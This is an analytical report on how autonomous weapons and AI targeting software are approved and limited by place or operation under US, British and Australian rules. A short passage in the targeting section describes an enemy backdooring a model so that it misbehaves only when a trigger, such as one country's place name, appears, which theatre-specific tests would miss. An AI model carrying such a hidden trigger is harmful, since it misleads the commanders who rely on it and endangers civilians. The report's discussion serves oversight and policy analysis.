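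### Four changes to the airbase system

The invented counter-drone system is exempt, so it has never been through senior review. Four changes show how far the exemption stretches.

Moving the system to the airport base should not by itself trigger senior review, because it would still defend a base and have a supervising operator. However, the commander must use it consistently with its testing, which included only 12 runs with civilian aircraft.

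Moving the system could also weaken its claim to the exemption, even though nobody has changed its hardware or its task. The exemption covers weapons that intercept attempted attacks. Any small drone over the remote desert base was probably hostile, but near an airport and a town many belong to hobbyists, surveyors or wedding photographers. A system that rams every quadcopter it detects there is doing more than intercepting attacks, and the directive does not specify how sure the crew must be that a drone is attacking.

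Sending the system forward to hunt drones over enemy territory would require senior review, because such offensive missions are not local defence. If engineers first had to develop a longer-range interceptor, both the development and fielding reviews would apply. If the unit took its existing equipment forward, only the fielding review would make practical sense, though the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

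The exemptions are hardest to apply between the base and the enemy's side of the front. A system is exempt if it is mounted on a crewed truck and protects that truck, or if it protects a column of uncrewed supply vehicles. Infantry advancing on foot are neither an installation nor a platform, so a system that protects them from the same drones seems to fall outside the exemptions. The directive does not define "installation", so it is unclear whether an artillery battery that stays in a field for two nights counts as one.

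If engineers remove the abort control, the system is no longer operator-supervised and needs senior review. It is less clear whether it needs that review if the control remains but the operator leaves. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by its design, which must allow an operator to stop an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage, and the operator's absence doesn't change the design. The same question arises when one operator is responsible for twelve sites at once.

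A commander who relied on that reading would break paragraph 2.12 of the directive, whether or not the system formally needed another approval. The tests and training assumed one attentive operator per system, so leaving a system unattended is inconsistent with them.

If the base wants the system to attack people who launch drones from beyond the fence, it needs senior review, because none of the exemptions for autonomous weapons allows a system to select people as targets. Even a non-lethal device that automatically dazzled them would need senior review, because the non-lethal exemption covers only materiel.

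Crewed aircraft are less straightforward because, although an aircraft is equipment, shooting it down usually kills the people inside. The exemption for defending bases and ships is limited to materiel targets and does not distinguish crewed from uncrewed machines. An authority approving a system for use beside a civilian airport would want to make that distinction itself.

Keeping the system in manual mode leaves some of these questions open. The operator then chooses each target, so the system behaves as a semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive's main text exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously, and this system has one. The directive's flow chart is looser and exempts a weapon if its users intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous one. If a unit deployed the interceptor and promised never to use the automatic mode, the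 system could therefore be exempt under the flow chart but not under the main text. Disabling the automatic mode in the software would be the safest way to resolve this conflict.

### When a tank formation scatters

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review that autonomous weapons usually need. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a "specific target group", which can be one formation of tanks but not every tank of one model. This rule is easy to apply to ten tanks driving in column along a road.

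Suppose the operator selects those ten tanks and launches a weapon with a camera and a trained model. Before it arrives, the tanks scatter into woods and villages where another unit has tanks of the same type. The weapon can recognise a tank by its shape but cannot identify the tank's unit. It may therefore attack a tank that nobody selected, which the definition excludes.

The directive partly deals with this in its description of "fire and forget" missiles. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the probability that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use a missile, especially how much time passes between selecting the target and the seeker switching on.

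Some simple geometry shows how much time matters. If a tank can move at speed *v* in any direction for time *t*, it may end up anywhere in a circle with this area:

area = π(*vt*)²

A tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 1 km in the two minutes that a missile might need to arrive, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 3 km². If a drone loiters for 40 minutes before it searches, the tank can be 20 km away and the area is about 1,260 km², 400 times as large. Real tanks in woodland would be slower, but the area would still grow with the square of the time. A drone that searches all of it for "those ten tanks" is in practice searching for any tank of that model.

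Under a strict reading, the loitering drone would count as autonomous and need senior review. Under a looser one, it would stay exempt because the definition uses the word "intended" and the operator intended to attack only the chosen formation. The directive sets no maximum time or search area that would decide between these readings. An approving authority could set a limit for one weapon, for example by requiring the operator to select the tanks again if they have been out of view for five minutes. Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions need updating rather than replacing, and such a limit would be a modest update.

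*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes the larger change of treating the whole kill chain, from first detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover networks whose separate parts all look exempt or fall outside it. The approval would also be much harder to write, because a network may gain or lose a sensor every day.

### Waivers and what the public knows

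In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in senior reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary for a waiver, a formal decision that can set aside the senior review and the checks in the table above. A combatant commander cannot request this waiver directly and has to persuade one of the four officials to do so.

The directive's waiver for autonomous weapons does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and complete a legal review, or the commander's duty to use it consistently with its testing and training. But the directive does not define "urgent military need", gives a waiver no expiry date and does not require anyone to publish it. The White House memorandum places two limits on its exception for contractors that the directive does not place on the waiver. When an agency keeps a company that has repeatedly broken the memorandum's policies, the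 exception may last no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it in writing within 30 days.

Congress has added its own reporting duties. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so the committees should know about any unpublished update, even if the public does not. The act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of waivers.

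Outsiders know very little about the reviews. The department does not publish a list of weapons that have passed, failed or received a waiver. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Because no approval has been published, outsiders cannot tell how detailed the scope clause is, and its strength depends on that detail.

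### The dispute over the directive

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has objected since the directive's first version that it is only a policy. The department wrote it, applies it to its own weapons, and can rewrite or waive it. The order to update the directive within 90 days makes it hard to dismiss the point that it is only a policy. CSIS points out that the order also puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Regular revision should keep the rules closer to the technology, but it also gives each administration a chance to loosen them every year.

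Several senators want at least part of the policy in law. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, argued that current law is not keeping up and that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents and share details of safety tests with Congress, according to the NOTUS news article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

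These proposals share a weakness with the directive. The Senate text relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS notes, does not explain what that judgement would look like. Putting the phrase into a statute would make it harder to remove, but the airbase would still not know how many screens one operator may watch.

Defenders of the directive value its flexibility and its clarity about who decides. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, describing one aim as a "common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon" of what the directive means. Without that understanding, a programme manager may wrongly believe that the department bans autonomous weapons and abandon a useful defence, or think there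 are no special rules and build something that three officials later reject.

The department also argues that the directive adds a safeguard. According to an article on the site of DoD ManTech, its manufacturing technology programme, all weapons already go through extensive tests and reviews, and certain autonomous weapons also need senior approval. This is a fair answer to the claim that autonomous weapons get an easier path, but it does not address Human Rights Watch's concern that the department can remove the extra step.

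The White House memorandum could lead the updated directive to loosen or tighten the approval rules, because it tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also calls for rigorous testing of AI systems. Two of its definitions bear directly on scope. "Reliability" means performing as required under given conditions, while "robustness" includes performance outside the intended ones. If the updated directive required officials to verify both, they would have to check how well the tank-hunting drone works over farmland and what it does if it strays into a city. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would rule out unannounced material updates to an approved weapon's software.

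### Congress and the new command

The Senate committee's bill contained its own rules for autonomous weapons. The shorter House version, which the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June, instead required the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House also ordered an update on the same day. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the final bill.

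The House committee released that final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). One section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, a description that nearly fits the airbase system. Another concerns autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in the bill's procurement and research titles mentions the directive, but the Senate committee's rules could still have survived in a later title.

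Statutes can also tie a standard to a specific date. S. 4697, a Senate bill in the U.S. Congress, refers to the Pentagon's 2022 strategy on responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If a law used that definition, the Pentagon could not change the legal standard just by rewriting the strategy. The drawback is that engineers might have to apply a 2022 document to models built in 2030.

The Pentagon is setting up a new organisation that could complicate the approval chain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained an internal memo of 30 November that set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. A four-star officer would run it and bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Each armed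 service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The command's approved mission is to integrate the forces and industry so that they can build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly. It includes no role in approving weapons. But the Pentagon wants the command to have "service-like authorities" and planned to discuss these with Congress by the end of December. The defence bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities already available if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

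The directive offers one precedent for such a command. It makes Special Operations Command, which runs America's special forces, responsible, like the armed services, for developing and testing autonomous weapons, certifying that their operators are properly trained and submitting the weapons for senior review. Special Operations Command also has the duties of a combatant command. If the new command received similar powers, one four-star officer could be responsible for developing a weapon, certifying its operators' training and ensuring that forces use it within the limits of its approval. The three officials in Washington would still have to approve any weapon that was not exempt. For exempt weapons, including most base defences against drones, far more would depend on who inside the command could reject them.

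## Approvals limited to one place or operation

The American directive on autonomous weapons does not require approvals to be limited to a named theatre. Other instruments can confine a system to one base, unit or campaign, and most of them also apply to ordinary equipment. The table compares several that an airbase commander might encounter, depending on whose forces run the base.

| Instrument | Who decides | What it can restrict | When it ends |
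|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The state's own reviewers | Targets, surroundings and methods of use | No fixed date, but a modified weapon or new evidence calls for another review |
| US Army urgent release | A senior Army equipment official | Usually the units and quantities that one urgent need requires | Usually when the need ends or a fuller release replaces it |
| US Army conditional release | A senior Army equipment official | Use of equipment with known shortfalls | When the Army has fixed the shortfalls and grants a full release |
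| British release to service | An authority acting for the head of the service | How crews may fly and arm one type of aircraft | With the aircraft's service life, after many amendments |
| British approval of AI risk | An official whose seniority depends on the risk | Places, times and functions | No fixed date, but a material change of scope calls for a new assessment |
| Host-nation consent | The government of the country concerned | Territory, airspace, equipment and hours | On the agreed date, or when the host withdraws it |

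### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The word "some" makes limited approvals possible. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews, included in its *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, reviewers who find a weapon lawful only in certain situations can demand changes to it or approve it with restrictions, which should then go into the rules of engagement or standard operating procedures.

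Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use. They do not have to consider every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Whoever describes the expected use therefore strongly influences the review. If the file on the airbase system describes a remote desert with closed airspace, the lawyers reviewing it may never consider the risk to airliners.

The treaty leaves each state to decide who carries out the review. Buchan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. The reviewer can be a standing committee, one official or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could properly review a complex AI system, because the review needs technical experts and legal knowledge well beyond the law of armed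 conflict. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders rarely learn what conditions they contain.

The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes a US government statement describing at least two stages of review. Lawyers first check whether the law of war prohibits the weapon in itself, and later check each operation that uses it. The second check is more likely to catch a problem peculiar to one theatre, but by then the weapon has arrived and the commander wants to use it.

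Buchan gives an example of a restricted approval for an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and engages its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions. An approving authority might set similar limits on conditions for safety reasons, but here they help commanders comply with the law.

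Buchan proposes that reviewers impose stricter conditions if technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. Reviewers could limit the system to defensive use, limit it to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. The desert airbase system would easily meet the first condition and would meet the second for much of the year.

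### When one review is not enough

A trained model's performance depends on its surroundings, so a single review may not stay valid. Buchan adds that good test results may be partly luck when nobody can explain how a model reaches them. A system that keeps learning in use can also develop behaviour that no reviewer has examined.

Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat the review. Some states and scholars want it to continue throughout the system's life. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires another one only after a material change. For instance, software that defends a country's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel.

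The move to the airport differs from both examples because nobody modifies anything. The obligation also covers new "methods" of warfare, but moving a system probably doesn't count as one under Buchan's description of a method as the general way in which forces use a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing. A lawyer could nevertheless argue that automatic interception beside an airport is a new method.

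Other wording gives lawyers more grounds for requiring a new review. Buchan quotes a 2016 British statement promising further review after any change in a system's "use or capability", which could easily include a move to the airport. The ICRC's guide calls for a new review when evidence emerges about how a weapon performs in operations, even after the state has bought it. Under that rule, repeated false launches at the second base would trigger a review, but the move itself might not.

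The most practical solution is for the lawyers to state in the first review what surroundings they assumed. If they wrote "no civilian air traffic within 20 km", the second commander could see at once that the review did not cover the airport. Without that line, the commander would have to work out what the lawyers had assumed, possibly years later and without access to the classified file.

A country that buys the system from an ally cannot rely on the ally's review. The ICRC's guide requires the buyer to obtain the relevant data and conduct its own review, because the two states may have joined different treaties and may plan to use the weapon differently.

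### Urgent and conditional release

The US Army issues equipment to soldiers through a step called materiel release. A full release certifies that equipment is safe, suitable for its purpose and supportable, meaning that units will have the spare parts, manuals and training they need. A conditional release lets units have equipment that does not yet meet all these requirements, with restrictions on its use and a plan to fix the shortfalls.

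An urgent release meets a specific operational need, such as defending one base against a new kind of drone attack. The Army's testers support it with two documents. The safety confirmation lists the remaining hazards and the limits within which crews can operate the equipment safely. The capabilities and limitations report describes what the equipment can and cannot do, as far as the testers have learned so far, often from a short test. The receiving command accepts the equipment knowing that the evidence is incomplete.

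For the airbase system, the safety confirmation might specify how far people must stay from the launcher. The fact that only 12 of 300 runs involved civilian aircraft would belong in the capabilities and limitations report. A commander who read only the safety confirmation could follow every safety rule and still not know that the evidence is weakest for civilian aircraft.

In British military aviation, each type of aircraft has a release to service, a document that sets the limits within which crews may fly it and use its equipment. An authority acting for the head of the service issues and amends this document. Two special clearances are available when time is short. One permits a use for which engineers have only limited evidence. The other, an operational emergency clearance, permits a use outside the normal limits when the operational need outweighs the extra risk. A squadron that relied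 on an emergency clearance in a war could not assume that the clearance also applied to training flights at home.

Both countries thus have a recognised procedure for approving a system before its tests are complete. A temporary approval could become permanent, because a system that has worked for a year under an urgent release will have many supporters, and the engineers who should finish its tests may have moved on to other urgent work. An expiry date would require a new decision, but if that decision were late, a base could have to switch off its only defence.

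### The counter-drone guidance

The Pentagon's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026, published on 2 October, is meant to shorten several of these steps. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones, will keep a store of technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures for weapons safety reviews, Vincent reports. Several Pentagon offices must also create one department-wide process for letting tested systems run on military networks, and cut the wait from months to days or weeks.

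Sharing hazard data between sites should save a lot of duplicated work. If engineers at a desert base have already measured how far debris from an interceptor falls, nobody needs to measure it again at an airport. But the desert team's hazard list will be incomplete for the airport, because the team had no reason to study a collision with an airliner. A reviewer who starts from that list has to work out what is missing, which is harder than checking what is there.

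The corrected version of 5 November changes officials' incentives. According to Vincent, they must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

There is a good argument for recording refusals, because an official who refuses approval is seldom blamed for a drone attack months later, while the people on the base live with the consequences. But the task force that receives these reports is also responsible for removing obstacles to counter-drone weapons, and its spokesman has promised that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". An official with doubts about 12 test runs may therefore find it easier to approve than to refuse. If the department does not track hasty approvals as carefully as refusals, it will learn only about mistaken refusals.

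A rough calculation shows why the two bases deserve different answers. All the figures are invented.

cost of waiting = attacks × share the system would stop × deaths per attack

cost of fielding = harmless objects × failure rate × deaths per wrong launch

Suppose each base suffers two drone attacks a month, each attack kills one person on average, and the system would stop half the attacks. Each month of waiting then leads to an average of one more death at each base. In the desert, nearly all the harmless objects are birds, so a wrong launch usually wastes an interceptor and kills a bird. Waiting for better evidence is therefore hard to justify there.

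At the airport, 3,000 airliners pass each month. If one wrong launch in ten brings down an aircraft with 150 people on board, a wrong launch kills 15 people on average. Fielding the system saves lives overall only if its failure rate per airliner is below 1 in 45,000 (3,000 × 15). By the earlier rule, engineers would need about 135,000 clean test runs to show this with 95% confidence, and they have 12. Average deaths are also too crude a measure, because the government would have to explain why it shot down an airliner. A more realistic measure would require even stronger evidence.

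Nobody will carry out 135,000 runs. The airport base would do better with manual mode, or with a lock that blocks any launch near an aircraft broadcasting its position. The lock would also need testing, but engineers can test a simple rule far more thoroughly than a trained model's judgement. The memo's emphasis on speed could help if it gets the lock approved in weeks.

### British levels of approval

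British policy covers a much wider range of software than the American directive on autonomous weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, applies to weapons, planning tools and some personnel software, but not to ordinary, low-risk office tools.

Under JSP 936, each use of AI gets a rating based on how likely and how serious its ethical risks are. Minor and moderate risks stay with the large organisations that hold their own budgets, such as the service commands, which can delegate them. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies, such as the committee that approves investments. Critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI that helps to apply physical force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

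The rating depends on the risk that remains when the safeguards are working, so a tight limit can allow a lower authority to approve the system. If the airbase team promises to use automatic mode only in closed airspace, the remaining risk might be moderate and a service command could approve it. With airliners overhead, the same system might need approval from ministers. This is sensible as long as the limit holds. If controllers reopen the airspace and the crew leaves the system in automatic mode, the command is running a risk that it had no authority to accept.

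JSP 936 requires officials to look again at how people control the system, and whether the lines of responsibility are still clear, when the context of use changes. They must also define the operational design domain in which the AI has shown acceptable performance, and find ways to constrain its behaviour, such as limits on area, time or function. So the move to the airport would require fresh work even if the software were identical. A team that buys a civilian drone must identify how military conditions differ from those the drone was designed for and test the AI in military conditions, with particular attention to what an enemy might do.

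Every budget-holding organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When AI passes from a development team to an operational command, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk. If the system then behaves outside acceptable bounds, the command must stop using it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

These rules are demanding, but in its cover note the ministry calls the publication an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. How strict the rules are in practice depends heavily on how often teams adapt them.

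The legal review runs alongside these approvals. The minister Goldie (2022) told the House of Lords, in *Autonomous Weapons*, that military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the review and that their assessment feeds into the instructions and authorities for each system. The lawyers' conditions can reach the crew through those instructions.

### Brimstone in Afghanistan

The rules of one campaign can change a weapon's design, as happened with the British missile Brimstone. It entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005 for use against columns of armoured vehicles. Its small radar compared echoes with stored signatures of such vehicles, so a pilot could launch it towards an area without picking out each tank, and the missile would find a target by itself. The crew could limit its search to part of the ground, and it would destroy itself if it found nothing there.

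Afghanistan had few tank columns, and the targets were often small groups or single vehicles close to civilians. A radar could not tell an insurgent's pickup truck from a farmer's. According to the usual account, the rules of engagement required the aircrew to identify the target and stay in control of the attack, which ruled out the original radar-only missile. The ministry paid for an urgent modification that added a laser seeker. From about 2008, crews could mark a vehicle with a laser and steer the missile away if a civilian appeared.

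The rules are secret, so outsiders cannot check which provision excluded the first version. But a narrower rule for one theatre led to a new capability within a few years, and the modified missile could still use its radar.

The restriction did not apply everywhere. In September 2011, British Tornado aircraft reportedly fired salvoes of the original radar-guided version at armoured vehicles in Libya, where a column in open desert was much closer to what its designers had expected. Limiting the restriction by theatre left the radar mode available for such attacks without also permitting it in Afghanistan, where it could have endangered drivers.

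Theatre rules can also become looser. The ICRC (2026) sees a recent trend towards relaxing limits on where forces may use autonomous weapons and against which targets. A commander who has relied on strict rules of engagement to make up for a vague approval loses that protection when the rules loosen.

### Australia's "system of control"

Australia relies on a series of controls rather than a single approval. In 2019 its government described a nine-stage "system of control" to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The stages run from the government's strategic priorities through testing and legal review to rules of engagement and targeting directives, and an evaluation after use informs the earlier stages. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, compares this with the controls on an ordinary rifle. The government decides to buy it, testers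 check that it works, instructors train the soldier, and orders limit when the soldier may fire.

On this view, a person does not always have to approve the final shot. Designers and commanders can exercise control earlier, for example by programming a weapon not to strike where it cannot assess the danger to civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons will find this standard too generous, since someone far away may have set the limit months earlier. Still, it fairly describes how armed forces already control weapons such as the automatic guns on ships.

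Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, thinks the approach is a useful framework with important parts missing. It does not specify how well a machine must perform at each stage, or how later stages enforce the limits set in earlier ones. Because it mostly describes what the armed forces already do, they could adopt it without changing anything. Spreading control over nine stages also makes it easy for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked legal compliance.

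The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for an AI system at each stage of its life. When the system moves from the buyers to the units that will use it, the department must document the transfer. Before the handover, the outgoing officer must accept the system's risks, limitations and controls in writing and explain them to the incoming officer, including how people will control the system. Officials remain accountable for their earlier decisions.

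If the desert airbase were Australian, the second commander could therefore ask for a named officer and a written list of limits. The policy requires AI to perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", but it has no table like the British one showing which risks need a more senior signature, and it sets no expiry date.

Australia must legally review a new or materially modified weapon before it enters service, under an internal rule that the Australian Department of Defence released in response to a freedom-of-information request. Under the March policy, staff are to seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and at which stages a review is necessary. Buchan notes that Australia's guide allows reviewers to find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations", which could include the terrain or the distance from civilians. The guide also extends reviews of autonomous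 weapons into their time in service, which is more than Buchan thinks the treaty requires.

### Permission from other states

A commander with every national approval may still need a foreign government's consent. Forces based abroad normally operate under an agreement with the host, which may restrict their weapons, flights and radio frequencies. Military aircraft, including drones, also need permission to cross another country's airspace. A system approved for a whole theatre may therefore be usable in only some of its countries, and those limits may depend on diplomatic agreements rather than test evidence.

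Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after the White House ordered the update of the autonomy directive. He warned that an incident of friendly fire or civilian harm could lead an ally to restrict American access, bases or overflight. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons based in their territory or passing through it, and how regularly.

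The letter contains a warning and a set of questions, but no example of an ally withdrawing consent over an autonomous weapon. The incentive it describes is still plausible, because an enemy who fools the airbase system into ramming a light aircraft may do more damage through the political reaction than by hitting the base. If the host then closed the airfield, American forces would also lose the tankers, hospital flights and spare parts that depended on it. An approving authority that considers only the risk at the base will underestimate the harm a failure could do.

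Briefing the host in detail is also risky, because a list of the decoys that fool a system would be valuable to an enemy and the host government may leak it. The host could instead receive the area, the hours, the types of target and the name of an officer who can switch the system off, without the supporting test results.

Under JSP 936, British forces always apply British legal and ethical standards abroad, and their AI should also be compatible with the standards of the country where they use it, where reasonably practicable. When British forces use an ally's AI, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer should check as far as possible that the ally will use it in line with that policy, but Britain has much less control once the ally has the software.

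In a coalition, each government can also limit what its own troops do, even under a foreign commander. NATO members call these limits caveats. Suppose the airport base is in an allied country and a partner nation's crew runs the night watch. Headquarters has approved automatic mode from 22:00 to 06:00, but the host forbids launches over the town and the crew's government permits only manual mode. The crew may then use only manual mode and may not launch over the town, despite the headquarters approval.

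These restrictions are harder to apply when one country builds the software and another acts on its output. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from a partner's model at 02:47 and has ninety seconds to decide. The commander asks the legal officer whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet specify which applies, and that in practice Australian commanders follow whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

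It proposes that the legal officer ask, among other questions, whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike regardless of the partner's standard. That is the right question, but ninety seconds is a short time to consider it for the first time. The coalition could settle much of it beforehand by listing which of the tool's functions each nation's crews may use, and on which kinds of target. Each government would have to tell its partners what it forbids, but some keep their rules of engagement secret even from allies.

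## AI that recommends targets, and general-purpose models

The Australian commander with ninety seconds to decide is acting on output from software that cannot fire a weapon. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, attributes this gap to a mistaken assumption that the software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the strike.

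In their invented example, people make every decision, but they choose from a list that the software has selected and ranked. An analyst asks for targets in an area, and the software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts to produce the list. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

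Software of this kind still needs other permissions. Claude, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic, received a federal cloud-security authorisation in June 2025 for sensitive but unclassified military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The authorisation is evidence about data security, but it does not show that the model can identify a missile launcher in a particular country. It also does not settle who decides whether a targeting program that worked in one theatre may recommend targets in another.

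### What a theatre limit would attach to

An interceptor is in one place at a time, but an analyst in Virginia might use targeting software on a server in Ohio to study vehicles in the Middle East and, ten minutes later, vehicles in Korea. A theatre limit on such software therefore has to refer to where the possible targets are. The approving authority must also decide what to attach the limit to.

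| The approval names | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One version of a language model | The same version serves every theatre and can do many tasks |
| The application | One targeting program | Staff may use it to draw a map or to propose a strike |
| The data feed | Images of one region from two satellites | What staff do with the results |
| The user group | Trained analysts at one headquarters | The same analysts may work on another region |
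| The task | Proposing vehicles as possible targets | New data or a new model may make the results worse |

An approval should name the version of the model that was tested. According to the court's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before it enters operational use, partly by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its responses with human ones. The model then stays the same until a new one replaces it. These tests are useful, but a general set of prompts provides little evidence of how well the model ranks targets in one theatre.

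A limit on who can use the model is the easiest to enforce, because an administrator can close an account. A limit on what they can use it for addresses the possible harm more directly, but is hard to enforce when the model accepts almost any typed request. For example, an analyst authorised only to summarise reports can ask which sites in them matter most, and so start a target list.

Much of the distribution shift between theatres comes through the data feed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which a system rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine performs poorly against an enemy with irregular tactics. They also warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only when a certain trigger appears. If the trigger were a place name in one country, tests with data from another would probably miss it.

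A useful approval would combine all five. It might permit trained targeting staff at the southern headquarters to use version 5 of the program, with one named model, to propose military vehicles as targets. It could limit the program to two named satellite feeds and to vehicles inside a listed boundary, and forbid staff to use it to propose people as targets.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, suggest building such limits into software layers that the state owns, separate from the commercial models. The models would only produce analysis. The state's layers would decide which model handles a request, apply the restrictions, keep the logs and require a person's approval before any consequential action. A headquarters could then change one theatre's limits without asking a company to change its model. The design is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

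### Maven and the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the clearest example of one program that serves many theatres. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon created to turn large volumes of sensor data into intelligence. Staff see the results on a digital map. CSIS describes Maven as intelligence and targeting software that was not built to plan missions or coordinate thousands of drones in real time.

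Officials have confirmed the broad outline of how US forces used AI against Iran. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said publicly that advanced AI tools were helping staff sift data and that some work that used to take hours or days now took seconds. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

The details about Maven come mainly from the press. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), which drew on a memo by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, reported that every combatant command already used the system. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven had integrated Claude and that US forces were using it widely in operations against Iran. The California court's order confirms only that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that contractors had built it into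 some of their products.

In a memo dated 9 March, Feinberg set out to make Maven a formal programme with stable funding by the end of September. He promised that this status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. If the reports are right, Maven had reached every command before it had that status. Testers may well have examined it earlier, but a commander could not assume, just because a headquarters had it, that anyone had tested it for that theatre.

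The Pentagon may also use chatbots more directly. *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) reports that a defence official described a possible use in which a generative AI system would rank a list of possible targets for people to check. The disclosure came while the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an Iranian school, but the timing is no evidence that AI software proposed the school as a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics were still concerned about speed in September, when they told a Washington hearing that AI targeting might outpace human checks.

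### The revised targeting doctrine

American doctrine may give this software a larger role. *Le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. Under the earlier approach, a human operator started each action. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement.

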